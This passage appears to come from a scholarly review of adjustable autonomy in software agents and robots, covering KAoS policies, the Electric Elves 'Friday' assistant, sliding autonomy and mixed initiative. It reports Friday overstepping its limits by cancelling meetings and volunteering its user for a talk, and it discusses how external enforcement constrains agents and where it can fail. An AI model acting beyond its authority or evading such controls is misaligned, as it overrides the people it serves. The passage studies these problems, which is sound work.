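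KAoS deals with the second situation. It is a set of software services that Bradshaw's group developed with funding from NASA and the US defence research agency DARPA. People use it to write policies, which are rules about what agents may or must do. An authorisation policy permits or forbids a class of actions, and an obligation policy requires a class of actions or waives that requirement. Each policy also specifies whom it applies to, what priority it has and where it is enforced.

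Bradshaw and colleagues contrast such policies with the norms that other researchers were giving to agents. Designers typically built those norms in beforehand, or the agents learned them and considered them when deciding what to do. Compliance depended on incentives or penalties. KAoS policies can change while the agents are running. They apply whether or not an agent consents to them or even has any information about them, and where possible they prevent a forbidden action instead of punishing it afterwards. An agent could therefore be very simple, or badly written, and still comply.

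An administrator writes a policy in a graphical program. A directory service checks it for conflicts with the policies already in force, such as one policy requiring an agent to do something that another forbids. The service then sends the policy to the "guards" responsible for the agents concerned, and each guard activates an "enforcer", the software that blocks or allows the action.

Bradshaw and colleagues illustrate this with a military exercise in which a fictitious country, Arabello, joins a coalition that is hunting a hostile submarine. Arabello's headquarters has forbidden its agents to send messages to anyone outside. Its administrators then permit one intelligence agent to send the coalition reports about enemy submarines, and they give this permission higher priority than the ban. KAoS detects the conflict, keeps the permission and replaces the ban with three narrower ones. Arabello's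 other agents still may not write to outsiders, the intelligence agent may not write to outsiders who don't belong to the coalition, and it may not send the coalition anything except the submarine reports. After a person approves the result, the enforcers apply it. No one changes the intelligence agent's own program or asks for its agreement.

Administrators also choose what happens when no policy covers an action. They can permit everything that no policy forbids or forbid everything that no policy permits. Bradshaw and colleagues call the first a democracy and the second a tyranny. The choice matters most for capable agents, which are more likely to come up with an action that nobody thought to write a policy for.

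In KAoS, authorised people and some of the infrastructure's own software agents can approve and enforce policies. An agent could therefore be under firm external control even when no person was involved in the decision. Schreckenghost and colleagues describe their procedures as close to Bradshaw's policies, because people decide who does what within fixed constraints. However, the procedures rely on software that follows them as written, while KAoS is meant for agents that might not.

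### What enforcement has to rely on

KAoS can enforce limits without an agent's cooperation only if the agent's actions have to pass through something that other people control. The strongest enforcement is in the operating system or in the virtual machine, the software environment in which the agent's program runs. An agent needs these to open a file, send a message or use the processor, so an enforcer there can block any program, however it is written. Nomads, a companion system to KAoS, can also limit how much processor time, disk space and network capacity an agent uses, and how fast it uses them. These limits stop an agent that tries to overload the network.

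Other enforcement also works without the agent's agreement, but it needs a little help from the programmer. On one DARPA platform, programmers had to replace a reference in their code with the KAoS version before their agents could join a group that KAoS governs. They had an incentive to do so, because agents without the change could still run but typically had very limited permission to deal with the others.

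The enforcer also has to recognise the action. Blocking all messages to outsiders is easy, because each message has an address. Arabello's permission is harder to apply, because it depends on whether a report is about an enemy submarine or one of Arabello's own ships. The exercise used a filter that examined the content. A mistake in the filter would let a forbidden message through or stop a permitted one, even if the rest of the system worked perfectly.

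The enforcer usually sits at the resource it protects, such as a database. If the administrators don't control the database, they may have to put the enforcer with the agent instead, where it works only as long as they control the computer the agent runs on. Bradshaw and colleagues intended KAoS to keep enforcing its policies while parts of it were failing or under attack, but the tests they report in the same paper measured how quickly KAoS resolved conflicts between policies, not how well it resisted an agent trying to get around them.

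Obligations are the hardest case, because blocking an agent cannot make it do something. If a policy requires an agent to report its status every five minutes, KAoS can check for the report and, if none arrives, try to find and fix the problem, reduce the agent's permissions or publish the failure to a service that tracks agents' reputations. These are the penalties that norms rely on, and they come after the agent has already failed to report. Alternatively, an "enabler" can query the agent's status every five minutes and send the report on its behalf. This works because another program can obtain and send the information, but it would not work for a repair that only the agent has the tools to make. For the same reason, it matters whether an agent has to shut itself down or others can stop it by cutting off its processor time.

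## Adjustable autonomy as the agent's own decision to hand over control

People write the policies in KAoS and choose the settings in a NASA procedure, and the machine works within them. In Scerri and colleagues' approach, the agent adjusts its own autonomy. They define adjustable autonomy as entities "dynamically varying their own autonomy", which specifies who does the adjusting, a question the 1999 symposium had left open. The agent chooses when to ask its user for a decision, how long to wait for an answer and whether to take the decision back.

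### An office assistant that cancelled the wrong meetings

Scerri and colleagues took up the problem because of Electric Elves, a system that handled it badly. Electric Elves, at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, gave each member of a research group a software agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday tracked its user's location and could contact the user by handheld computer, mobile phone or a dialog box on a workstation. It could either make or hand over four decisions: whether the user would get to a meeting on time, whether the user was willing to take on an open role such as giving a research talk, when to close the auction that filled such a role, and what (if anything) to order for lunch.

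Users generally know better than Friday whether they will make a meeting. But Friday cannot keep asking them, because interruptions take up their time, and an unanswered question also affects colleagues already in the meeting room.

The first version used C4.5, a program that learns decision trees from examples, because an earlier meeting scheduler had used it successfully. Friday recorded about a dozen features of each situation, then asked the user what to do and whether the user wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. From the answers it learned one tree for what to do and another for when to ask. Early tests were promising, but whenever Friday asked the user for a decision, it waited indefinitely for a reply, wasting the other attendees' time. The researchers then had Friday act on its own if the user did not answer within five minutes.

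This version ran 24 hours a day and failed in several ways. One Friday cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director because it had overgeneralised from its training examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. A third delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give.

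Scerri and colleagues blame the rigid way Friday gave control away and took it back. The time limit stopped Friday from waiting indefinitely, but forced it to decide in cases where it had learned to ask. Each of the repeated delays followed a correctly learned rule, but Friday never considered the whole sequence, so it missed that a single longer delay would have annoyed people less. Scerri and colleagues accept that C4.5 might in theory have learned to handle all this, but only with a very large amount of training data.

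### Strategies for transferring control

Their alternative is to have the agent plan several moves ahead. They describe each problem by six things, written ⟨A, α, ρ, ≍, d, E⟩:

| Symbol | Meaning | For a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent | Friday |
| α | The team's joint activity | Holding the meeting |
| ρ | The agent's role in that activity | Making sure its user arrives at the scheduled time |
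| ≍ | Coordination constraints between roles | Everyone has to attend at the same time |
| d | The decision | Whether the user will attend at that time |
| E | Everyone able to make the decision | The user and Friday |

The agent has two types of action. It can transfer control of the decision to any member of E, including itself, and limit how long it will wait. It can also change the coordination constraints, an action written D. For a meeting, D usually means a delay, which inconveniences the others but allows more time for a better decision.

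A transfer-of-control strategy is a planned sequence of these actions, which the agent follows until whoever has control makes the decision. With H for the human, A for the agent and D for a delay, H(5)A means "ask the user, wait up to five minutes, then decide yourself". The first version of Friday followed H whenever it had learned to ask, and the time limit changed this to H(5)A. Under HDHA, the agent asks the user, delays the meeting if no answer comes, gives the user more time and finally makes the decision itself.

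To compare strategies, the agent needs to know how good each party's decision would be, how soon each is likely to respond and what waiting costs the team. If EQ(t) is the expected quality of a decision made at time t, W(t) is the cost of having had no decision until then, and P(t) is the probability density of a response at that time, the expected utility of a strategy without a delay is:

EU = ∫ P(t) × [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt, taken from t = 0 to infinity

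P and EQ refer to whoever has control at time t, so the calculation has one part for each stage of the strategy. EQ already includes the expected loss from mistakes.

A delay turns back the clock on waiting costs. If the agent makes a change worth D_value minutes at time Δ, then the cost to subtract from a later decision is no longer W(t) but:

W(Δ) + [W(t − D_value) − W(Δ − D_value)] + D_cost

The first term is the waiting cost up to the delay, the bracketed term is the cost that builds up afterwards on the reset clock, and D_cost is the cost of the delay itself.

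### A worked example

Suppose Friday's own decision is worth 6 to the team and the user's is worth 10. The user takes 10 minutes on average to reply. The reply time has an exponential distribution, so a user who has been silent for five minutes is as likely to reply in the next five as they were in the first five. Waiting has no penalty at first, but the team loses 8 if there is no decision by minute 5.

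If Friday acts at once, the team gets a utility of 6. If it asks the user and waits for a reply, however long that takes, the team gets the user's better decision, worth 10, but loses 8 if the user is still silent at minute 5. The probability of that is e^(−0.5), or about 0.6065, so the expected utility of waiting is 10 − 8 × 0.6065, or about 5.15. Friday does best by asking, then acting just before minute 5 if the user hasn't replied. The expected utility is then 10 × 0.3935 + 6 × 0.6065, or about 7.57.

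Suppose that Friday can also put the meeting off by five minutes, which subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome. The last column below shows the same calculation for a decision on which Friday is much less reliable than the user, so its own choice is worth only 1.

| Strategy | Friday's decision worth 6 | Friday's decision worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once (A) | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely (H) | 5.15 | 5.15 |
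| Ask, then act at minute 5 (HA) | 7.57 | 4.54 |
| Ask, delay once, wait indefinitely (HDH) | 6.45 | 6.45 |
| Ask, delay once, then act at minute 10 (HDHA) | 7.92 | 6.08 |

The five-minute time limit, HA, is a good strategy in the first column but worse than waiting indefinitely in the second. Scerri and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent should eventually take control back if, at some point, the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the difference in quality between the user's decision and its own. At minute 5 that loss is 8, and the difference in quality is 4 in the first column and 9 in the second, so Friday should take the decision back only in the first. A fixed time limit ignores this difference, which is how an unanswered question could lead to a cancelled research meeting.

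Scerri and colleagues also found that a delay is most useful when the user is neither very likely nor very unlikely to reply soon. In the first column, a single delay adds about 0.95 before the penalty for delaying is subtracted. If the user's average reply time were one minute, it would add only 0.03, because the answer would nearly always arrive without the delay. At an average of one hour it would add 0.29, because the user would probably not reply even during the delay.

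The best number of delays depends on the case. In the first column, delaying at minute 5 is worthwhile if the penalty for it is less than about 1.57. The same threshold applies at minutes 10 and 15, since the silence so far doesn't change the user's chance of replying. If every delay carried a penalty of 1, Friday would therefore keep delaying for as long as the user stayed silent, much as the real Friday did almost 50 times. A penalty that rises with each delay prevents this, and it rises because colleagues mind the third delay more than the first.

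The example leaves out the burden of interrupting the user. With an average reply time of one hour, asking first is worth only 6.32, so if the interruption lowered that value by even 0.5, Friday should act at once. Such an agent hands over a decision only when it expects the team to gain. The off-switch game, a later model, applies the same condition to a robot deciding whether to defer to a person who may want to switch it off.

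### From the formula to a working agent

Friday's situation changes while it waits. Users answered in five minutes on average at a workstation but took an hour through the handheld computer, so the best strategy could change when a user left the office. The researchers therefore built Friday's reasoning as a Markov decision process, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action.

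In its simplest form, a state records who has control, whether anyone has responded and what time it is. In each state, the agent can transfer control, make a coordination change or wait. Value iteration, a standard algorithm, works backward from the possible outcomes to find the action with the highest expected reward in each state. The resulting list of actions is the agent's policy. It contains many strategies because Friday's actions depend on where the user goes and whether the user replies.

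For meetings, the researchers added the user's location and the original and current meeting times, which produced 2,800 states per meeting. The rewards reflected the value of the meeting and of the user's presence, and the penalties covered delays, colleagues' waiting time and interruptions. An infinite penalty ruled out a fourth delay. In one policy, Friday asks the user and waits if no reply comes. If the user is still not on the way as the meeting approaches, Friday announces a 15-minute delay.

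The model also assumes that any answer from the user is correct. This is reasonable for a question like "will you be 15 minutes late?", where the user has the best information, but it would be harder to defend for decisions where people make systematic mistakes. The formula doesn't require this assumption, since EQ can be as low for a human as for an agent.

### Seven months of use

Ten people used the new version between June and December 2000, and the agents ran around the clock. The Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. About half of most users' meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made half or more of these changes without involving its user. The agent chose the speaker in five of the seven auctions for research talks. A person stepped in for the other two because of exceptional circumstances, such as a first-time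 visitor.

None of the four early failures happened again. The remaining mistakes were usually small, such as handing control to the user a few minutes sooner than necessary. Group members sent very few emails about delayed meetings, and they ordered lunch through their agents so often that the owner of a local Subway restaurant wondered about marketing to computers.

This is encouraging, but the researchers were testing the system on themselves and ran no controlled comparison. They acknowledge that subjective feedback makes it hard to say whether a decision was optimal. Users also lost some privacy, since Friday posted their locations on a web page. Some began arriving a minute or two early to keep Friday from treating them as late and delaying the meeting.

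The auctions showed that an agent doesn't always need such elaborate reasoning. Bids arrived in a similar pattern each time and delay did the same harm, so the best strategy hardly changed. The researchers replaced the Markov decision process with three lines of code that gave the human team leader time to choose and then let the agent decide. On logs from three past auctions, the two versions closed the bidding within hours of each other.

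Scerri and colleagues generated random teams of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers to test whether complex strategies matter outside their own office. The best strategy involved more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. When the harm from waiting grew slowly, the agent usually did best to hand the decision to the most capable party and not take it back. When the harm grew fast, it usually did best to give that party a brief chance to decide and then act itself. Strategies with more transfers were mostly useful between these two extremes. These results depend on the assumptions behind the random teams, including that the harm from waiting grows exponentially and that the agent can always answer instantly but less well than anyone else.

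### Why the agent asks most at middling costs

The experiments also produced a result that Scerri and colleagues had not seen in earlier work. They varied the penalty for changing the team's plans and counted the states in which Friday's policy was to ask the user. As the penalty increased, the count rose and then fell, so Friday was least autonomous at middling penalties. One might instead expect Friday to consult its user steadily more as the penalty for delays grew.

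Friday can decide by itself when delaying a meeting would cause little disruption, because a mistaken delay does little harm. It can also decide by itself when a delay would be very disruptive, because it is confident that it should leave the meeting where it is. The user's better information matters most between these extremes, where Friday is unsure whether a delay is worth it.

The count followed a similar curve when the researchers varied how much harm came from keeping colleagues waiting, but for a different reason. When waiting did little harm, Friday's mistakes again did little harm too. When waiting did a lot of harm, Friday acted alone even though its decisions were poor, because a late reply would have been too harmful. This second case is more worrying for anyone who wants important decisions to go to a person, since high stakes and time pressure often occur together. Taking the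 harm of delay into account can therefore make an agent more autonomous where its judgement is least reliable.

Both results come from counting states in computed policies. They don't show how often Friday would have asked in practice, because users reach some states far more often than others.

### Constraints that expected utility cannot override

Once Friday was in daily use, users sometimes wanted to influence its reasoning. Some wanted to be sure it would hand them control in particular circumstances. Users also knew things about themselves that the designers did not, for example that they always answered if they were in the office when a meeting was due to start. Few users could express such knowledge as rewards and probabilities, and Friday would have needed many interactions to learn it.

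The researchers therefore gave users a form for writing constraints. A user could forbid a state, forbid an action in certain states, or require that Friday eventually reach a state or perform an action. Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. Others made Friday hand over the decision in certain states by forbidding every action there except asking.

Scerri and colleagues changed how the planner compares its options. It first checks whether an option could lead to something forbidden, then which requirements the option is sure to meet, and only then its expected utility. No amount of expected utility can therefore make up for breaking a constraint that Friday is able to keep. If the designer had used a large penalty for lunchtime meetings, a large enough benefit might still have outweighed it.

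If the constraints rule out every action in some state, the planner also rules out any earlier action that might lead to that state. For example, one constraint might forbid Friday from contacting its user during a lecture, while another allows it only to ask the user in the last five minutes before a meeting. If the lecture will run until the meeting starts, Friday can do nothing in those five minutes, so it has to settle the matter beforehand.

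Scerri and colleagues prove that their algorithm identifies the states from which Friday has no chance of breaking a prohibition. If a prohibition and a requirement conflict, the prohibition takes precedence by default, and Friday can notify the user of the conflict. The proof applies to the model, so it guarantees nothing about the real office if users move around in ways the model treats as impossible. Requiring Friday to ask the user also does not guarantee that the user will reply.

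Together, the users supplied ten distinct constraints. Applied together, these removed 1,180 of 2,760 states from consideration and cut the average number of available actions in the remaining states from about 3.3 to 2.5. They also made planning 28% faster, because Friday had fewer options to evaluate. No single user could or would supply all ten, so most of the choice was still left to the agent.

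Pynadath and Tambe had presented part of this work in 2001 as a reply to *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, which raised the questions of how to formalise "harm" and how an agent could avoid causing it without an impractical amount of computation. The constraints address the computation problem fairly well, because planning time grows only in proportion to their number. But users have to define harm themselves by thinking of each unwanted outcome.

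KAoS limits an agent from outside, whereas Friday's constraints are part of its own planning. Friday can therefore plan around a prohibition long before it applies, while an enforcer may block the forbidden action only at the last moment. But if Friday's planner has a fault, the constraints may fail too.

### User-based and agent-based autonomy

Friday combines what *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents* (Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) calls user-based and agent-based autonomy. The user controls part of the adjustment through the constraints, and the agent controls the rest through the expected-utility calculation. Under the paper's general definition of adjustable autonomy, which covers both approaches, the agent still selects who should make a decision. "User-based" therefore probably means that the user sets rules that the agent then applies, rather than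 that a person makes every selection, as when a flight controller marks one step of a NASA procedure as manual.

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) gives the person more control over what the agent may try. Its agents, such as delivery robots and self-driving cars, choose among four levels of autonomy, in which a human performs the action, approves it beforehand, supervises it or is not involved. The agent learns from people's approvals, refusals and overrides how much it can do alone in each kind of situation. It then picks the level with the lowest total penalty, which includes a penalty for using human help.

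The agent may choose only from the levels that its "autonomy profile" allows for that situation and action. If it expects to do better at a level outside the profile, it can ask to use that level, but a person must approve the change first. Friday, by contrast, could take any action that its user had not forbidden, so the user had to anticipate the problem.

Basich and colleagues point out that a very strict profile may keep the agent from ever finding the best policy, while a very loose one lets it act alone where it shouldn't. They recommend stricter limits where failure would be serious. Someone then has to estimate how serious failures would be before the agent has much experience, and the designers' initial tests may have made the agent look more competent than it is.

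### Dynamic adaptive autonomy

Friday gives up control because its user has better information. At the University of Texas, Suzanne Barber, Cheryl Martin and their colleagues studied agents that give up control to one another, even when all are equally capable. They called this dynamic adaptive autonomy.

Barber and Martin (2002), in *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, define an agent's degree of autonomy, for a goal it is actively pursuing, as the degree to which no other agent intervenes in deciding how to pursue it. They consider the common definition of autonomy as freedom from human control too narrow, because in a large system of agents the nearest human may have little to do with any one of them. But freedom from all outside influence would be too strict a requirement. Other agents can change an agent's surroundings, give it information that alters its beliefs, or tell it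 which goals or tasks to pursue. Barber and Martin treat the last of these as the main threat to autonomy.

The definition applies to one goal at a time. A thermostat is autonomous in keeping a room at a set temperature but not in choosing that temperature. Whether it is autonomous overall depends on which goal matters more to the person asking.

In *Sensible Agents*, Barber, Goel and colleagues (2000) let each agent choose one of three roles for each of its goals. A command-driven agent follows another's orders, an agent in consensus plans with others as an equal, and a locally autonomous agent plans alone. A locally autonomous agent that also gives orders to others is a master. Barber and colleagues demonstrated the idea with simulated naval ships whose radars interfere when the ships are close together and use similar frequencies. Each agent could choose a frequency for its own ship, accept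 one from a master or work out a joint solution with the others.

Martin and Barber (2006), in *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change*, describe each such arrangement with three sets, (D, G, C). D contains the agents that make the decisions, G the goals they decide about, and C the agents that must carry the decisions out. (This D has nothing to do with the coordination change D in Scerri and colleagues' strategies.) If the first of three ships takes command of the others, D contains only that ship, G contains the frequency goals of all three, and C includes the other two. Adjusting autonomy means changing who belongs to which set while the system runs. An agent rates a possible new arrangement by a simple formula:

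desirability = feasibility × (benefit − cost)

Feasibility is 1 if the agent can communicate with everyone involved and 0 if it cannot. The benefit is the expected improvement in performance, and the cost includes a penalty for leaving the current arrangement. If the best alternative scores above zero, the agent proposes it, and the others can accept it, reject it or make a counter-proposal.

Martin and Barber simulated three ships in 72 situations, which varied in factors such as whether communication worked and how far apart the ships were. They ran each of five arrangements 200 times in every situation. Having all three agents work alone was best in 44% of situations, consensus among all three in 13%, and a single master for all three in only 4%. In another 13%, it was best for one agent to command a second while the third worked alone. The remaining 26% were ties or had no clear winner.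 Agents that changed their arrangement to suit the situation outperformed those with fixed or randomly chosen arrangements.

The agents had a large advantage in this test because they could look up recorded results for every combination of situation and arrangement. The test is therefore good evidence that switching arrangements helps, but weaker evidence that agents can work out for themselves when to switch. However, Martin and Barber report similar results with a simple set of rules in place of the records.

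No humans took part, and Martin and Barber deliberately excluded questions of safety, trust and unequal ability. These limits matter when applying the scheme to an agent that works under a person. Any agent can dissolve an arrangement without the others' permission by telling them it is leaving. A command-driven agent could therefore stop taking orders whenever it expected the benefit to outweigh the penalty. In the experiments, this penalty was only a number that each agent subtracted in its own calculation.

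## Sliding autonomy and mixed initiative

Sliding autonomy and mixed initiative can describe the same machine, but they refer to different features. Sliding autonomy concerns whether control can move between a robot's software and a person steering it from a distance (teleoperation), while mixed initiative concerns who may take the lead. A robot can have sliding autonomy even if only one side ever starts the transfer of control. A group at Carnegie Mellon University ran the same team of robots with and without mixed initiative to compare the two.

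### Acting and monitoring as separate jobs

The Carnegie Mellon group began with the three robots that docked a suspended beam. Brookshire, Singh and Simmons (2004), in *Preliminary Results in Sliding Autonomy for Coordinated Teams*, wanted an operator to be able to help the software recover from unexpected errors. Full teleoperation was a poor alternative because steering several robots at once is difficult and the results may depend heavily on the operator's skill.

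By 2006 the team consisted of a crane, an arm on a wheeled base and a robot that carried the cameras. Their job was to build a square frame from four beams and four connectors. The connectors rolled on casters to roughly imitate conditions in space, so the crane had to hold each one still while the arm pushed a beam into it.

Sellner and colleagues divided nearly every task into an action part, which moved the robot, and a monitoring part, which detected failures and determined when the task was finished. Either the human or the software could do either part. For example, the software was good at pushing a beam into a connector, but it could not always tell when the beam was in, because the final gap was about the size of the error in its camera measurements. A person could take over the monitoring and look for other clues in the video.

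The opposite division of work was better when the camera robot lost sight of one of the bar codes that marked the parts. A person could guess where to point the camera, whereas the software searched blindly in a grid. But the person could not easily tell when the software had recognised a code, so the software kept the monitoring, along with control of the robot's wheels. Authority may therefore slide over as little as half of one subtask. *Human-Robot Teams for Large-Scale Assembly* (Simmons, Singh and colleagues, 2007) describes this as authority sliding at a fine degree of granularity.

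Other designers instead vary how the human's and the robot's inputs are blended. Munjal Desai and Holly Yanco's "sliding scale autonomy" combines the two so that the robot can operate between the usual fixed modes. Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a simple form of blending, built by Horiguchi and Sawaragi, in which the operator and the robot push on the same joystick. The robot pushes back when it detects an obstacle, and the combined force determines where the robot goes. In Sheridan's terms, the operator and the robot share control through the joystick, whereas control of the assembly robots is mostly traded.

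### Choosing who makes the next attempt

One person cannot watch three robots closely at the same time, so the assembly robots needed a way to decide when to call for help. Sellner and colleagues rejected fixed rules such as "try twice, then ask". Their software compares how long the task should take if the robot makes the next attempt with how long it should take if the human does. For the robot, the calculation is:

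expected time = P × T_success + (1 − P) × (T_failure + T_rest)

P is the probability that the robot's next attempt succeeds, given how often it has failed at this task. T_success and T_failure are the average durations of successful and failed attempts. T_rest is the expected time still needed after a failure, assuming the software again picks the faster party. The software does the same calculation for the human and assigns the attempt to whichever has the lower expected time.

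Suppose the robot's first attempt succeeds with probability 0.75, a success takes 60 seconds and a failure takes 120. The operator always succeeds, in 110 seconds. If the robot goes first, the expected time is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × (120 + 110), or 102.5 seconds, which is less than the operator's 110, so the robot should try. If it fails and its chance of success drops to 0.4, trying again would take an expected 162 seconds, so the software should call the operator. If the operator needed only 90 seconds, the expected time with the robot going first would be 97.5 seconds, so the robot should ask for help immediately.

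Under this rule, the system therefore calls on the best operators most often. The rule compares only times, so it does not account for what else those operators could be doing. Sellner and colleagues considered adding labour costs but left that for later work. The office assistant Friday did subtract a penalty for interrupting its user.

Operators rarely gave up control voluntarily, so the software's main way to request it back was to treat an operator's attempt as a failure once it had gone on much longer than usual. If an operator did return a task, the software would recalculate, very likely get the same result and assign the task to the operator again. Sellner and colleagues regarded this as a weakness, and one remedy they considered was to let operators state that they were unwilling to do a task.

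### The assembly experiment

The main experiment compared full autonomy and teleoperation with two kinds of sliding autonomy. In system-initiative sliding autonomy, the operator could step in only when the robots asked for help. In mixed-initiative sliding autonomy, the robots could still ask, and the operator could also take over any task, or either part of one, at any time.

Two project members served as operators. The researchers had hoped to use newcomers, but after 14 hours of training they were still three times slower than experts. Each operator built one side of the frame 12 times by teleoperation, 16 times with system initiative and 20 times with mixed initiative. Another 24 runs were fully autonomous, for a total of 120.

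Teleoperation took 729 to 911 seconds on average, depending on the operator, and succeeded in about 96% of runs. Full autonomy and both kinds of sliding autonomy were faster, averaging between 437 and 492 seconds, but full autonomy succeeded in only 75% of runs. Success rates generally rose with human involvement, so they were higher with mixed initiative than with system initiative, although one operator's success rate with system initiative was no higher than the robots achieved alone. The times exclude failed runs, so they understate how long the less reliable arrangements would take on a real construction site, where someone would have to deal with the failures.

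Operators rated the workload of teleoperation at roughly twice that of sliding autonomy. However, one of them found system initiative frustrating, probably because the robots kept interrupting. Earlier, *Results in Sliding Autonomy for Multi-robot Spatial Assembly* (Heger, Hiatt and colleagues, 2005) had reported that the operator's mental demand rose in proportion to the gain in efficiency. *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks* (Heger and Singh, 2006), by contrast, reported lower workload, with nearly the speed of autonomy and nearly the reliability of teleoperation. Sliding autonomy is clearly easier on operators than teleoperation, but it is less clear how much attention each further improvement requires from them.

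The experiment is weaker evidence about who should have the initiative. In the system-initiative runs, operators worked on something else, with the screen and video off, until a sound alerted them. In the mixed-initiative runs, they watched constantly. Mixed initiative may have succeeded more often because the operators were watching, because they could step in, or both. These explanations are hard to separate, since being able to step in is of little use to someone who isn't watching. One operator was also slightly slower with mixed initiative than with system initiative. The difference was not statistically significant, but Sellner and colleagues suspect that this operator sometimes took over work the robots would have done faster.

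They recommend system initiative when operators are scarce and the robots can reliably detect their own errors. They recommend mixed initiative when the robots miss most of their errors, because a robot that has not detected a problem will not request help.

An operator who has been doing something else also has to find out what went wrong. In a second experiment, 32 people played a video game between trials, then watched a recording of a docking attempt and identified why the robot had asked for help. They answered fastest after five to ten seconds of video with a simple drawing of the beam and connector, and most accurately after 20 seconds. A designer who relies on robots to ask for help has to allow for this delay or accept more wrong diagnoses.

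### Whether "sliding" adds anything to "adjustable"

Sellner and colleagues write that "sliding autonomy" corresponds to what Dorais and colleagues call adjustable autonomy. They preferred "sliding" because they felt "adjustable" suggested a level fixed before the task starts. That meaning fits the test of NASA procedures but not Dorais and colleagues' definition, which covers changes while the system is running.

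The term "sliding autonomy" doesn't specify who can change control of a task either. Sellner and colleagues note that only the operator can do so in many of these systems, but in their own system-initiative mode the operator had to wait for the robots to initiate a change. Sliding autonomy is therefore best understood as a robotics name for adjustable autonomy, with an emphasis on frequent changes to small pieces of a task.

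The Carnegie Mellon assembly robots added a modest new feature. *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues, 1997) explains that NASA's 3T software could already keep monitoring while a person acted. The assembly robots could also act while a person monitored. This is a useful improvement in how designers divide the work, but it doesn't require a separate concept of autonomy.

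### Allen's definition and its levels

Jiang and Arkin trace the term "mixed initiative" to J. R. Carbonell, who used it in 1970 for a teaching program that held a dialogue with its students. In an ordinary teaching program, the computer asks questions and the student answers. When students can ask questions too, either side can direct the conversation.

James Allen, who worked on dialogue and planning systems, gave one of the most widely cited definitions of mixed initiative in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a 1999 set of essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues. He described a flexible way of interacting in which each agent, human or computer, contributes what it does best. In the most general cases, the agents' roles are "opportunistically negotiated" while they solve the problem, rather than settled in advance.

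Allen's description applies "in the most general cases", and he also allowed for weaker forms. He distinguished four levels, which the table illustrates with a program that helps a dispatcher plan deliveries.

| Level | What an agent may do | What the planning program might do |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolicited reporting | Volunteer important information | Mention that a bridge has closed |
| Subdialogue initiation | Start a side exchange to clarify or correct something | Ask which of two depots the dispatcher meant |
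| Fixed subtask initiative | Take the lead on subtasks assigned in advance | Always choose the routes |
| Negotiated initiative | Work out with the others who should lead | Offer to plan the northern deliveries while the dispatcher handles a complaint |

At the lowest level of mixed initiative, the program does little more than interrupt the dispatcher. At the highest, the dispatcher could refuse the program's offer, suggest a different division of the work or hand over the whole plan, and the program could respond in the same ways. Much of the disagreement over mixed initiative arises because authors have different levels in mind.

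In the 2004 paper that separates what an agent can do from what it may do, Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues use a semi-autonomous Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, as an example of a machine that falls short of mixed initiative. Allen's levels help to explain why. The owner clears the floor and starts the robot, and the robot cleans. Each does something the other would do less conveniently, but their roles stay the same however the work goes. The robot cannot offer to do the hall while the owner moves the chairs, or negotiate with the owner over who does the corners.

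If the robot beeps when it gets stuck, it is volunteering information, which is Allen's lowest level. It arguably also leads a fixed subtask, because it chooses its own path across the floor. The Roomba clearly fails only the standard of negotiated roles, which requires more than working towards the same result with a sensible division of labour.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, was concerned more with unwanted help than with negotiation. In the 1990s, some software designers wanted agents that would act on a user's behalf, while others wanted better tools that users would operate themselves. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out twelve principles for combining the two approaches. Several concern what an agent should do when the user's goals are uncertain, including when to ask the user and how to limit the harm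 from a wrong guess.

His example was LookOut, an addition to Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opened a message that seemed to be about a meeting, LookOut could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted this, or do nothing. It chose the option with the highest expected utility. If p is the probability that the user wants the help, the expected utility of each option is:

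p × (utility if the user wants help) + (1 − p) × (utility if the user does not)

Suppose the utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, are these:

| Option | User wants help | User does not want help |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Acting is best if the user wants help, because a question wastes a little time. Doing nothing is best if the user does not, but a needless question is much less annoying than a needless appointment window. If p is the probability that the user wants help, the expected utility is p for acting, 0.6 + 0.2p for asking and 0.8 − 0.6p for doing nothing. To maximize expected utility, LookOut should do nothing below a threshold of p = 0.25, act above a second threshold of p = 0.75, and ask in between.

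The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting should then be higher. It should be lower when the user is in a hurry, because missing a chance to help is worse. A larger screen also lowers the threshold, because an unnecessary window is less likely to cover what the user is looking at.

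Treating questions as more annoying makes LookOut stay quiet in some cases where it would have asked, and act without asking in others. If a needless question is worth only 0.4, asking is best between 0.40 and about 0.67, and LookOut now acts without asking between 0.67 and 0.75. If a needless question is worth 0.2 or less, asking is never better than both acting and staying quiet. A designer who wants to spare users from questions may therefore end up with a more autonomous system, unless the designer also assigns a lower value to unwanted actions.

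The probability came from a program that classified the text of each message. Horvitz's team trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it continued to learn from what the user did. LookOut waited longer before offering help with long messages, because users preferred that. If LookOut couldn't work out a day for the meeting, it might show the relevant week instead. If a user ignored its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

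LookOut and Friday both used expected utility to decide whether to involve their users, but Friday had to estimate whether its user would answer in time, while LookOut had to estimate whether its user wanted help at all. LookOut's users could also start the scheduling themselves by clicking an icon, restrict the program to acting only when they clicked it, or set the two thresholds directly.

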